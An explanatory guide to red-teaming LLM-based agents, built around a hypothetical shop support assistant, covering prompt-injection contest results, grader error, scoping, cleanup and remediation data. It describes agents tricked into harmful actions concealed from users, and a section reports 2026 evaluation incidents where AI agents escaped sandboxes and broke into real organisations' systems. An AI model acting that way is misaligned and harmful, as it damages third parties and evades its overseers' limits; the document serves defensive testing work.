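The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public contest with government institutes and AI developers, offering $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios involved tools, code or a computer screen, and participants controlled one piece of outside data in each, such as an email or web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply hid that from the user.

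| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 12,000 | About 19,600 |
| Success rate | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

These two models had the lowest and highest rates. The final results leave out four trial scenarios. Even the lowest rate means about 60 successes, spread across a third of the scenarios.

The requirement to hide the action lowers the rates. When Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action, its reply met the remaining conditions only about 24% of the time, so counting the action alone would have given a rate of roughly 2%, four times the published figure. The higher figure is more relevant to a shop that has paid an improper refund.

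Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A skilled attacker could probably exceed these rates, though, because the attempts include beginners' efforts and early drafts. When the organisers reran 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model, 2.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B. Many attacks also failed when rerun on the model they had originally worked against.

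Staff at several of the companies whose models were tested co-wrote the paper, although the organisers hid the models' names from participants. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records further rounds through August 2026, followed by a bug bounty on agents as companies deploy them. The 2025 rates are already a poor guide to current models, but the later rounds help keep the attacks up to date.

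### Mistakes by automated graders

A program can reliably check a payment record, but judging whether a reply is harmful is harder, and testers often use another model to do it. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack that involved translation scored 96.0% when a program checked only that replies contained no refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model judged the content. On one target, 31 of 50 selected replies only translated the request back into English.

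*ATTCK-R* (2026) compares its grader with people's verdicts on 279 cases. The grader wrongly reported a violation in 15 of 157 harmless cases, a false-positive rate of 9.6%. It missed 18 of 122 real violations, a false-negative rate of 14.8%. The rate it reports is therefore

observed rate = (1 − false-negative rate) × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

If an attack succeeds in 2% of attempts, this grader would report a success rate of about 11%, because in 1,000 attempts it would catch 17 of the 20 real successes and wrongly count about 94 failures as successes. Such a grader is tolerable when most attempts succeed but nearly useless when few do, unless people check everything it flags.

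Testers can estimate the true rate by subtracting the grader's false-positive rate from the observed rate, then dividing by one minus the sum of its false-positive and false-negative rates. This works only if the grader's error rates on the system under test match those used in the formula. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on both. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the grader makes different kinds of error on each system.

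Stopping at the first reported success makes false positives a bigger problem. With a 9.6% false-positive rate and independent errors, a grader that checks 20 harmless replies has about an 87% chance of flagging at least one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends collecting several flagged replies for each case before counting it as a success.

An attacker's text may also influence the grader. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that harmless-looking additions reversed the verdicts of general chat models in 57% to 100% of cases, even though the harmful content stayed the same. It recommends checking a sample against human verdicts and reporting both precision (the share of reported successes that are real) and recall (the share of real successes that the grader finds).

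### Harmless requests and untested parts

An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so OWASP recommends also testing harmless use, including whether detectors raise too many false alarms. For example, a shopper who pastes in a suspicious email and asks whether the shop sent it should get an answer, even if the email contains instructions.

Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 questions a day, 10 of them attacks. A filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless questions will stop nine or ten attacks a day, but it will also block about 200 harmless questions. The operator needs both figures to decide whether the filter is worth using. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of systems that supervise language models, reports false alarms alongside detection rates for this reason.

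A low success rate also applies only to what the testers tried. OWASP advises testers to set minimum coverage in advance and to report every gap, including untested ingestion routes. Part of the report for the support assistant might look like this.

| Part | What the testers did | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket form | 300 wordings, one run each, no successes | Attachments and languages other than English |
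| Refund tool | Seven kinds of direct call, all handled correctly | Several calls at once |
| Memory between conversations | Nothing | Everything |

Without the last column, a manager might read "no successes in 300 runs" as a verdict on the whole assistant.

Automated attackers also vary from run to run, so testers need to record each run. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran AI penetration testers 400 times against one unchanged target, with 100 runs per model. When an attack succeeds half the time, even 100 runs leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so one failed run is weak evidence that a weakness is absent.

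### Ranking a rare disaster against a frequent leak

Ranking findings by success rate alone would put the wrong one first in many reports. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom, so their 57% average success rate is a poor measure of the danger. CAISI argues that large-scale data theft should not be ignored even if its success rate is low.

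Suppose testers find that the support assistant reveals the name of an internal tool in 20% of attempts and emails a shopper's address and order history to a stranger in 1 of 200 attempts, or 0.5%. The operator guesses what each success would cost and assumes 1,000 attempts a month.

| Finding | Expected successes | Cost of each | Expected monthly cost | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
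| Tool name revealed | 200 | £2 | £400 | Largely, by renaming the tool |
| Private details emailed | 5 | £5,000 | £25,000 | No |

The email comes first, and would still come first if the £5,000 guess were ten times too high. The 0.5% rate is also uncertain, since one success in 200 is compatible with a true rate above 2%.

Even if the expected losses were equal, the email should come first, because nobody can recall it. OWASP allows testers to lower a finding's rank if an alert would let someone intervene in time, but it warns against dismissing severe outcomes just because testers rarely see them.

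The minor leak deserves a higher rank if it makes the serious attack easier. If knowing the tool's name helps an attacker get the email sent, testers should report the two findings as one chain and rank the chain by the harm the email could cause.

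## How is a test of a live system kept within bounds?

Before the test starts, the operator and the testers agree on rules of engagement, which include a scope that lists what the testers may attack. The rules also set limits in case an attack succeeds. For example, if the testers will try to make the support assistant email a shopper's address to a stranger, both sides agree whose address to use, who will play the stranger, and how to stop the assistant if it starts sending anyone else's.

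### Who can give permission?

Setting the scope starts with an inventory of models, data stores, keys, tools and suppliers. *AI pentest scoping playbook*, by the security practitioner devansh, lists 87 questions, and devansh considers an operator who can't answer all of them unready to set a scope. That seems too strict, because an operator who rents a model can't find out how the developer filtered its training data, and doesn't need to know this to test a refund tool. The operator does need to answer some of the other questions first, such as who controls ingestion and whether the operator has a legal right to test the system.

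A shorter approach is to ask what the worst outcome would be and work out with the testers how to simulate it, as Schellman, which sells such tests, recommends in *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024). For the support assistant, the worst outcomes might be a large improper refund and a leak of B's tickets to A, so the inventory can begin with the components involved in those.

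| Component | Owner | Whose permission the testers need |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki pages and tickets | Shops A and B | Both shops, because a test of their separation puts both at risk |
| Assistant, gateway and refund tool | The operator | The operator |
| Vector database and inference server | The operator, on rented cloud machines | The operator, and the cloud provider if its terms require it |
| Language model | The model provider | The provider, through its terms or a written answer |
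| Payment and email services | Outside suppliers | Each supplier, unless the testers use dummy services |

The operator can't authorise an attack on a supplier's computers. It can let testers send hostile prompts through its own account, but only as far as the supplier's terms allow. Because those terms change, the operator needs to read the current versions shortly before the test, keep dated copies, and ask the supplier in writing about anything unclear, such as whether load tests or attacks run by AI agents are allowed. The supplier's automatic defences might still suspend the account. If the testers have a separate account, a suspension won't cut off customers.

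devansh advises getting every authorisation in writing, with names, signatures and dates. A published disclosure policy is weaker ground, as the dispute over CodeWall's test of McKinsey showed.

### A short scope for the support assistant

devansh expects a scope document to run to 10 or 20 pages. Its core might look like this.

| Part | In scope | Excluded | What this leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
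| Chat window and API | The live service, from two test accounts at each shop | Real shoppers' accounts | Faults that affect only old or unusual accounts |
| Vector database | Any operation on a copy, and reading marked chunks on the live service | Changing or deleting live chunks | Whether live write permissions match the copy's |
| Gateway | A copy with dummy keys | The model provider's servers | Whether the provider leaks prompts |
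| Refund tool | A copy with a dummy payment account, and two £1 calls on the live service | The payment company's systems | Whether the live payment key has a spending limit |
| Staff | Approval of invented refunds | Deceptive phone calls and emails | Whether a caller could talk someone out of a password |

Real attackers can ignore the third column, so someone at the operator needs to accept each risk in the fourth or find another way to check it. For example, the payment company could confirm the key's limit in writing. A written statement can't establish whether staff would resist a persuasive caller, so that risk remains unchecked until the operator pays for a different test.

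### The live service, a copy, or both

| Where | What a test can establish | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Live service | Whether the actual firewall, permissions and staff behave as intended | Real shoppers receive planted answers, lose private data or lose the service |
| Faithful copy | Whether an attack works against the same configuration, even if it destroys data | The copy differs from the live service, or still has a connection to it |
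| Both | Whether a result from the copy also holds on the live service | Testers mistake one for the other |

It usually makes sense to test on both the copy and the live service. The testers can make their full set of direct calls to the refund tool on the copy, then repeat two of them on the live service. The first requests £1 for a test shopper's own damaged order, which should go to a card the operator controls. The second requests £1 for another test shopper's order, which the tool should refuse. If both calls give the same results as on the copy, the operator has spent £1 and has some evidence that the two tools enforce the same rule.

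Testing on a copy of the system can still affect real people. If the operator makes the copy by restoring a backup, it may contain real shoppers' email addresses and a working key to the email service, and a planted ticket could then cause it to email those shoppers. Before anyone attacks the copy, the testers try to reach an outside address from inside it, and the operator replaces every live key with a dummy.

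### Limits while the test is running

The testers mark the accounts and documents they add to the live system. Each test shopper has a recognisable name, and each planted ticket contains a unique phrase and concerns an invented product. The testers keep a register of what they planted, where and when. The operator could also add a filter that hides planted tickets from real shoppers, but the testers would then be attacking a slightly different system from the live one.

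**Spending.** If the testers run 300 tickets ten times each, at 20,000 tokens per run and £2 per million tokens, the bill is £120. If an automated attacker writes ten versions of each ticket and runs each version ten times, the bill rises to £1,200. The operator can give the testers their own key with a spending cap, set at the provider or gateway so that a faulty test script can't bypass it. Simultaneous requests can push spending past the cap, so it needs to be lower than the most the operator can afford to lose.

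Operators can limit the exposure of real people's records by planting invented, marked ones before the test. A tester who finds a way to read another user's tickets can then prove it with a marked ticket. If a real ticket appears anyway, the tester stops, notes the time and the kind of data, and tells the operator without opening another. Under devansh's rules, testers may not take users' data out of the system unless the operator has explicitly authorised it for a demonstration, and they must report critical findings immediately. Schellman encourages testers to show the full impact of a finding within the agreed scope. Testers can do both if the operator plants enough marked records, since 50 invented tickets demonstrate a bulk leak as well as 50 real ones.

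The rules name several people who can stop the test, at least one of whom is available at any hour, and list events that require them to do so, such as a payment of real money or a request to an address outside the scope. Whoever stops the test should revoke the testers' key, disable their accounts and pause the assistant's tools. Telling an attacking agent to stop is not enough, because the agent may not obey. The operator rehearses stopping the test before the first attack and measures how long the last request takes to finish afterward.

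### Removing what the testers planted

If testers delete a planted chunk from the vector database before removing its ticket from the queue, the import program may put the chunk back that night.

1. Delete the ticket or wiki page.
2. Delete its chunks, and clear any cache that might hold an answer based on them.
3. Repeat the search that used to find the chunk, directly and through the assistant.
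4. Compare the assistant's saved notes with a snapshot from before the test, and remove what the test added.
5. Disable the test accounts and revoke the keys.
6. Give the operator the register, so that it can repeat the deletions if it ever restores a backup made during the test.

In step 4, a search for the marked phrase can miss the planted instruction, because the model may have written it into memory in its own words. If the operator trains models on past conversations, it also needs to leave out the test conversations.

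### The eight phases of OWASP's Manual

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, sets out eight phases that cover the whole course of a test of models, applications and agents. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described the phases in more detail in July, when a draft was open for public comment, so some details may have changed since.

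1. **Planning and scoping.** The team sets objectives, gathers the right skills and agrees the rules of engagement.
2. **Reconnaissance and fingerprinting.** Testers learn about the system's design and defences, for example by inferring the model's family from how it refuses requests.
3. **Surface mapping.** They chart every point where someone could reach or influence the system, mark the trust boundaries, and turn the map into a test plan.
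4. **Exploitation.** They attack, with methods grouped by the kind of harm each one aims at.
5. **Persistence and escalation.** They check whether a compromise outlasts the chat session, through memory or tools, and whether it can lead to forbidden actions.
6. **Post-exploitation and impact.** They establish what data the attack exposed, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is.
7. **Evaluation and reporting.** They measure success rates and false alarms, and report to executives, engineers and compliance staff.
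8. **Post-engagement and remediation.** They pair each confirmed attack with a way to detect it and add it to the automatic tests that run before each software release.

The phases don't have to run strictly in order. If testers at the two shops discover in phase 3 that the assistant also queries a courier's database, they need to go back to phase 1, because nobody has asked the courier for permission. Phase 5 also affects planning, because testers who deliberately plant something that survives a session need to know beforehand how to remove it.

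### Records and legal privilege

Phase 7 produces a document that lists the system's weaknesses, and a court might order the operator to hand it over. TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law* reports on a panel at RSAC 2026, a security conference, where security consultant Kip Boyle warned that the other side in a lawsuit may be able to obtain test records, and that a finding the company knew about and chose not to fix could be particularly damaging.

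Attorney-client privilege can protect some communications with lawyers from disclosure, but Boyle said that copying a lawyer into emails doesn't create it. Attorney David Patariu advised companies to consult a lawyer before testing begins, because claiming privilege after engineers have finished a test looks like an attempt to hide documents. The advice appears to concern American law, so an operator elsewhere would need to ask a local lawyer.

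Patariu expects regulators and boards to ask what a company tested, what it found and what it did afterwards. The panel thought a company that had documented its testing would be better able to answer than one that had kept no records.

This is hard to reconcile with devansh's rule that testers must destroy all test data when they finish. The operator can resolve this by deciding in advance which records to keep. It can delete customers' details that a tester captured by accident, since they serve no purpose after the repair. It has reason to keep the scope, the signed permissions, the log of attacks and the record of repairs, because they show that it acted responsibly. If a dispute has already begun, the operator needs legal advice before deleting anything.

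### AI agents that left their test environments

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during capability evaluations. These tests measure how well a model can attack computers, typically by asking it to find a piece of text hidden on a simulated network.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs. Anthropic intended the models to have no internet access and told them in the prompt that they had none. But the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look for the hidden text they had to find. In six runs, the models reached real systems and gained access to three organisations. In one incident,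 a model published harmful software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour, including one at a security company that the model had not set out to attack.

The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By 30 July it had managed to reach two organisations, and neither had noticed anything. It has since promised to expand its monitoring of test transcripts and to check its suppliers more rigorously.

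Other customers of Irregular had similar incidents. Meta confirmed its case to Fortune (2026) in August. In a statement quoted by The News, it blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave one of Meta's models unintended internet access. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models, also supposed to be offline, had exploited a real website that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. Irregular paused those evaluations and added safeguards to the environment.

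Google's case dates from May but became public only in September, after a newspaper report. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that Gemini models that should have been offline gained access to three companies' systems and stopped once they identified the companies as real. Google said it had not announced the incidents because its safety measure had worked. Stopping probably limited the damage, but the models had already gained access to all three companies, so the boundary had failed. Google said Irregular had changed its testing processes.

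Calcalist reports that Irregular concluded the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all stem from one underlying problem, so these cases aren't independent evidence of how often such failures happen. According to The Record, Irregular blamed the matching name on human error and noted that someone can register a fictional company's name as a real domain after the test has been designed. Testers can avoid this by using web addresses that end in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing.

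The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The prompt listed the simulated networks in scope and several systems that were off limits, but it didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but according to OpenAI, the evaluation had started three days before the discovery.

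### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's evaluation environment was meant to keep agents off the internet while letting them install software from an internal package service. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to get out. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the evaluation, and on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop. |
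| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents had taken control of the package service, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume with a rebuilt service. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the breach and stop the evaluation. |

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The 27 June decision was made before that period, so the public account of it comes from OpenAI's own report.

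OpenAI has since restricted outbound connections and put two separate layers of network control around high-risk code. Staff who receive an alert from its new monitoring system now have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also building tools to halt evaluations quickly, including when nobody answers an alert. It says the new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it already knew the details of the incident when it made that claim.

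### What this means for penetration tests run with AI agents

AISI's rate was about 8% of runs and Anthropic's about 0.004%, but neither rate predicts how often an agent used to test the support assistant would stray. The evaluations ran without the safeguards that developers add to their public products, and Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its production setup cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of their earlier level. But a penetration tester can't count on this protection, because an agent may need weaker safeguards to carry out any attack.

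An ordinary test also has a real target whose owner has agreed to it, so the tester doesn't need to tell the agent that everything around it is simulated. That removes one source of the confusion in Anthropic's cases. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had spelled out the scope. The AISI case makes it hard to be confident that such wording is enough, because that prompt listed what was in scope and agents still crossed the boundary.

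An agent attacking a test copy of a support assistant needs to reach only that copy, a dummy payment service and the agent's model provider. A firewall the agent can't alter should block everything else, and a tester can confirm this from the agent's machine before the run. Any service the agent can use, such as a package repository, is part of the boundary and needs testing too.

OpenAI also lists impossible tasks among the causes of its incident. A penetration test can easily set an impossible task by accident. If an agent is told to obtain a refund by any means and the refund tool has no flaw, it may look for a flaw in the payment company's systems. Its instructions therefore need to let it give up, for example after 200 attempts, and report that it found nothing.

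On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew which evaluation had caused the alert, and they let it continue. A rule that stops a test only for unexplained alerts would not have stopped that evaluation. Stopping whenever an agent tries to leave the scope is safer, even if the reason is known.

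## What have practitioners found, and do the flaws get fixed?

A test protects the two shops only if somebody fixes the flaws it finds. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, publishes figures on how often its customers fix them. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), written with Cobalt, analyses more than 16,500 of Cobalt's tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) focuses on AI and includes a survey of 455 security leaders and practitioners.

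The main percentages are shares of different things.

| Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|
| 32% high risk | All findings from tests of AI systems |
| 12% high risk | All findings from all tests |
| 38.4% resolved | High-risk findings from tests of AI systems |
| 77.3% resolved | High-risk findings from tests of APIs |
| 52% resolved | All findings from all tests, whatever their severity |

About 32 of every 100 findings from tests of AI systems are high risk. Customers fix about 12 of those and leave about 20 open. Cobalt says two stay open for every one that customers fix, but its figures give a ratio of about 1.6 to one.

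The 32% doesn't show that AI systems have more serious flaws than other software. If a test of an ordinary website finds 25 flaws and a test of the support assistant finds 9, and three are serious in each case, the high-risk shares are 12% and 33%. Cobalt argues that the gap can't be a novelty effect because it was the same a year earlier, but a consistent difference in how testers record minor flaws would also produce a stable gap.

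### More repairs, but slower ones

Customers resolved 38.4% of high-risk AI findings, up from 21% a year earlier, but the median time to resolve one rose from 19 days to 36. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) optimistically attributes this to teams fixing the easy flaws first, then turning to those that needed a new design, a supplier's help or a retrained model.

This is possible because a median time to resolve leaves out findings that are still open. Suppose a team closes three findings in 12, 19 and 36 days and leaves two harder ones open. Its median is 19 days. The next year it closes three similar findings just as quickly, and two harder ones in 60 and 90 days. Its median rises to 36 days, even though no kind of repair has become slower. Cobalt's explanation is therefore plausible, but the same figures could also result if teams closed more findings and took longer on all of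 them.

Cyentia Institute also reports a half-life, which is the time a team takes to resolve half of its high-risk findings. This measure accounts for findings the team leaves open. Across all kinds of system, the half-life is 10 days for the best teams and 249 days for the slowest tenth.

### What the testers found

Prompt injection was by far the most common of the AI flaws that Cobalt lists.

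| Kind of flaw | Share of AI findings | Share of that kind rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Insecure output handling, such as running code from a reply | 10.2% | 24.4% |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 6.2% | 28% |
| Excessive agency, such as a tool with more power than it needs | 4% | 37.5% |
| Insecure plugin design and model theft | 0.5% | 50% |

If "severe" here means "high risk", prompt injection accounts for about 40% of high-risk findings, or 13 of the 32 in every 100 findings. The 50% in the last row means little because that row covers only 0.5% of findings.

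The label a tester gives a flaw can affect who fixes it. If a planted ticket makes the support assistant pay an improper refund, one tester may record it as prompt injection and another as excessive agency. A finding labeled prompt injection is likely to go to whoever maintains the model, while one labeled excessive agency is likely to go to the owner of the refund tool, who can probably fix it sooner.

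### Why AI findings stay open

Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026) reports three obstacles to fixing AI flaws from Cobalt's study. Too few staff understand both security and AI. Repairs to the model itself often have to go through its supplier. And most AI projects are new, so their security processes are immature.

Ownership can also be split within one company. For the support assistant, a product team may write the system prompt, while a payments team runs the refund tool and a support team decides which tickets the search can use. Each team could reasonably expect another to deal with a hostile ticket.

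The nature of the flaw matters too. Suppose a test produces two findings.

| | The refund tool ignores who owns an order | The assistant follows instructions in tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The payments team | The product team, the support team and the model provider |
| Repair | Compare the order's owner with the login token | Reword the system prompt, add a classifier or change the model |
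| Retest | Repeat a few direct calls | Run hundreds of tickets, including new ones |
| Result | The tool refuses every improper call | The attack success rate falls from 10% to 0.5% |

The payments team can close its finding the same day. The other repair has made the attack 20 times less likely to work, but an attacker who can open 100 tickets still has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰), if the attempts are independent. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs (2026) that every measure against prompt injection lowers the probability but doesn't bring it to zero. An operator who closes a finding only when the attack can never work may have to leave this one open indefinitely.

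It is easier to make the opposite mistake and count an unrepaired flaw as fixed. A single retest of an attack that succeeds 10% of the time will fail nine times in ten, even if nobody has repaired anything. The resolution rate for prompt injection could therefore be too high in some companies and too low in others, depending on what they accept as a repair.

It helps to report the two findings separately. The payments team fixes the refund tool, and a named manager decides whether to accept the remaining injection rate, given what an attacker could still make the assistant do. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, tells ReversingLabs that he would likewise spend less on hardening the model's inputs and more on limiting what it can reach.

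Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with part of this. He fears that companies will respond to every flaw by adding an approval step, and that an agent with too little freedom won't be able to find and repair its own faults. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. That may suit mistakes that staff can reverse, but detection would come too late once an email has sent a shopper's address to a stranger. Checking who owns an order also doesn't remove any ability that the support assistant needs.

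### When managers don't want the result

Cobalt's reasons are mostly practical, but Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) found in *Organization Matters* that managers sometimes resist the red team's results. They interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming generative AI, including company testers, outside contractors, engineers, a product manager and university researchers. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

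Eleven participants said red teaming came only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive rework and a late launch. One tester said his boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that they should let the defenders (the blue team) win.

Another tester examined AI software for weather prediction. His team got into the back end, paused the sensors that supplied the system, and generated false disaster reports. The company's leaders at first considered using the reports to promote the product on social media, but later angrily ordered the team to stop. The defenders couldn't fix the weakness because it was in the system's architecture.

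If a manager stops a test early, the statistics don't include the flaws it would have found. A company could therefore report a high resolution rate because its testers had learned to avoid findings that were hard to fix.

Another participant described limits on what he looked for. He tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive words, and said a manager had told testers to avoid attacks already published online because the engineers would have fixed those. That seems a poor assumption, since only 38.4% of Cobalt's high-risk AI findings were resolved, and retrying a known attack takes little effort.

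The red teams also tended to have less authority than the people whose work they criticised. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. On another, the red team consisted of four part-time interns.

These accounts show how an organisation can suppress a finding, but not how often it happens. The researchers recruited participants through social networks and asked them to recommend others, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience. They also excluded people whose work didn't concern harm to users, so the study is more informative about harmful content than about exposed databases. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming earlier, when changing the design costs less. Microsoft's account of red teaming 100 products describes a more established team, but it comes from the company, whereas the study's participants could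 speak anonymously.

### Can automated testers replace people?

In Cobalt's survey, 78% of security teams said that automated tools had missed critical flaws. Support for fully automated testing fell from nearly a third of teams to 9% in a year. The largest group, 47%, preferred to automate routine checks on less important systems and have people test critical ones. Cobalt says scanners that send one query at a time can't find flaws that appear only over several steps, such as when an attacker gradually persuades an assistant to misuse a tool.

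In the interviews, too, 11 of the 15 red teamers who discussed automated tools had high hopes for them but didn't rely on the ones available, which participants called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. But one participant used ChatGPT to rewrite a piece of misinformation in many versions, which let a small team run a much larger test.

The 78% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts teams that have seen at least one miss, which doesn't show how often tools fail. A team that uses a scanner for long enough will probably see a miss, and human testers miss flaws too. Cobalt also sells testing by people, so it benefits if customers lose faith in full automation.

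A poor opinion of scanners may not apply to AI agents, which can plan, read an error message and try something else. CodeWall's agent reportedly found the flaw in Lilli that McKinsey's own scanners had missed, and OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws while escaping from their test environment. Those cases show that agents can find serious flaws, but not that they find more than people do. A fair comparison would give agents and people the same copy of a system and the same amount of time. Judges would check every finding without knowing whether it came from an agent or a person, and the comparison would count false alarms and actions outside the scope. It would also need several runs of each agent, because results vary so much between runs.

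Until an operator has such evidence for its own kind of system, it makes sense to divide the work between programs and people. For the support assistant, a program can rerun 300 tickets every night while people look for unexpected ways a ticket could lead to a refund.

### How OWASP ranked the risks in 2026

Cobalt's figures are counts of what testers found. The *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (OWASP, 2026), published in August, combines experts' opinions with records of incidents. The examples in the table are from the support assistant.

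| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | A ticket steers the assistant |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A reply contains another shopper's address |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The assistant can issue refunds of any size |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | An update installs a compromised library |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | The operator trains a model on tickets that an attacker wrote |
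| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | One account runs up a huge bill |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The assistant invents a returns policy |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | A reply lists the assistant's tools |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | A search for A returns B's chunks |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | The chat window runs code from a reply |

ReversingLabs explains that the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Software classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 of them, or 86%, to assign each to a risk, so accounts that give different totals may be describing the same data. The vote counted for three quarters of each risk's ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

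A simple version of the calculation, with invented scores out of 10, shows the effect:

combined score = 0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × incident score

A risk that scores 10 in the vote and 1 in the incident data gets 7.75 overall, which ranks it above a risk that scores 7 in both. A risk that scores 2 in the vote and 9 in the data gets only 3.75. The data can move a risk up or down a little, but a risk with a high vote score usually still ranks high.

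Prompt injection would have missed OWASP's top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP's document attributes this to a "defense effect", in which teams fight prompt injection so hard that few clean examples reach a public database. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences work.

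Cobalt's data make that reading doubtful, because prompt injection was its testers' most common AI finding, and it would seldom succeed if defences worked well. A simpler explanation is that public vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in named software products. If someone uses a ticket to trick one shop's assistant, there may be no product flaw to record, and the operator has little reason to publicise the incident. Both explanations are reasons to treat the low count as unreliable, but only Invicti's gives any reason to trust the defences.

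Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data. Invicti quotes OWASP's warning that a wrong answer becomes a wrong action when it drives a tool call. The incident data may also overrepresent misinformation because the public can easily notice a false answer, whereas the victim of a data leak may never learn of it.

A fall in rank doesn't mean a risk has shrunk. OWASP widened the definition of improper output handling even as the risk fell from fifth to tenth, and the vector database's ninth place doesn't show whether a particular operator's database requires a login. The voters' interests may also affect the ranking. OWASP has sponsors that sell AI security, and Palo Alto Networks, another seller, says it contributed to the list. An operator can use the ten risks to check a test plan for obvious gaps, but their order is a poor guide to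 how likely each one is in its own system.

### Does testing reduce later incidents?

Cobalt's data, the interviews and OWASP's ranking cannot show whether testing reduces incidents. Cobalt found that teams with a continuous testing programme were 4.5 times as likely to resolve critical findings within three days as teams that tested only for compliance or occasionally. That is an association with faster repair, not with fewer incidents, and companies that run such programmes may also have more capable engineers, which could explain the faster repair. Cobalt's sample also leaves out companies that never paid it for a test.

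Senior executives and practitioners in the survey disagreed about whether flaws were fixed on time. Of the executives, 57% said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners agreed.

Penetration tests also can't prevent some incidents. In Cobalt's survey, 19% of organisations confirmed an AI security incident, and 44% of those incidents involved staff using AI tools that their employer hadn't approved. Testing the support assistant wouldn't stop an employee from pasting customers' details into a different chatbot.

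To measure how testing affects incidents, researchers could randomly choose which of a group of similar operators to test first, then compare incidents over the following year. They would need to install the same monitoring at all of them. Otherwise, the newly tested operators might improve their logs, notice more attacks and appear to have become less secure.

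## How often should tests be repeated?

An operator can repeat tests on fixed dates, after each change to the system, or continuously, with a program that runs attacks every night. Each schedule catches flaws that the others miss.

| Schedule | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | Faults that built up without anyone noticing, such as old accounts that still work, and attacks nobody knew about last time | Anything that appears and does harm between two tests |
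| After a change | Faults that the change introduced, often before shoppers meet them | Changes nobody noticed, and new attacks on parts that stayed the same |
| Continuous | Known attacks that start working again | Attacks that nobody has added to the program |

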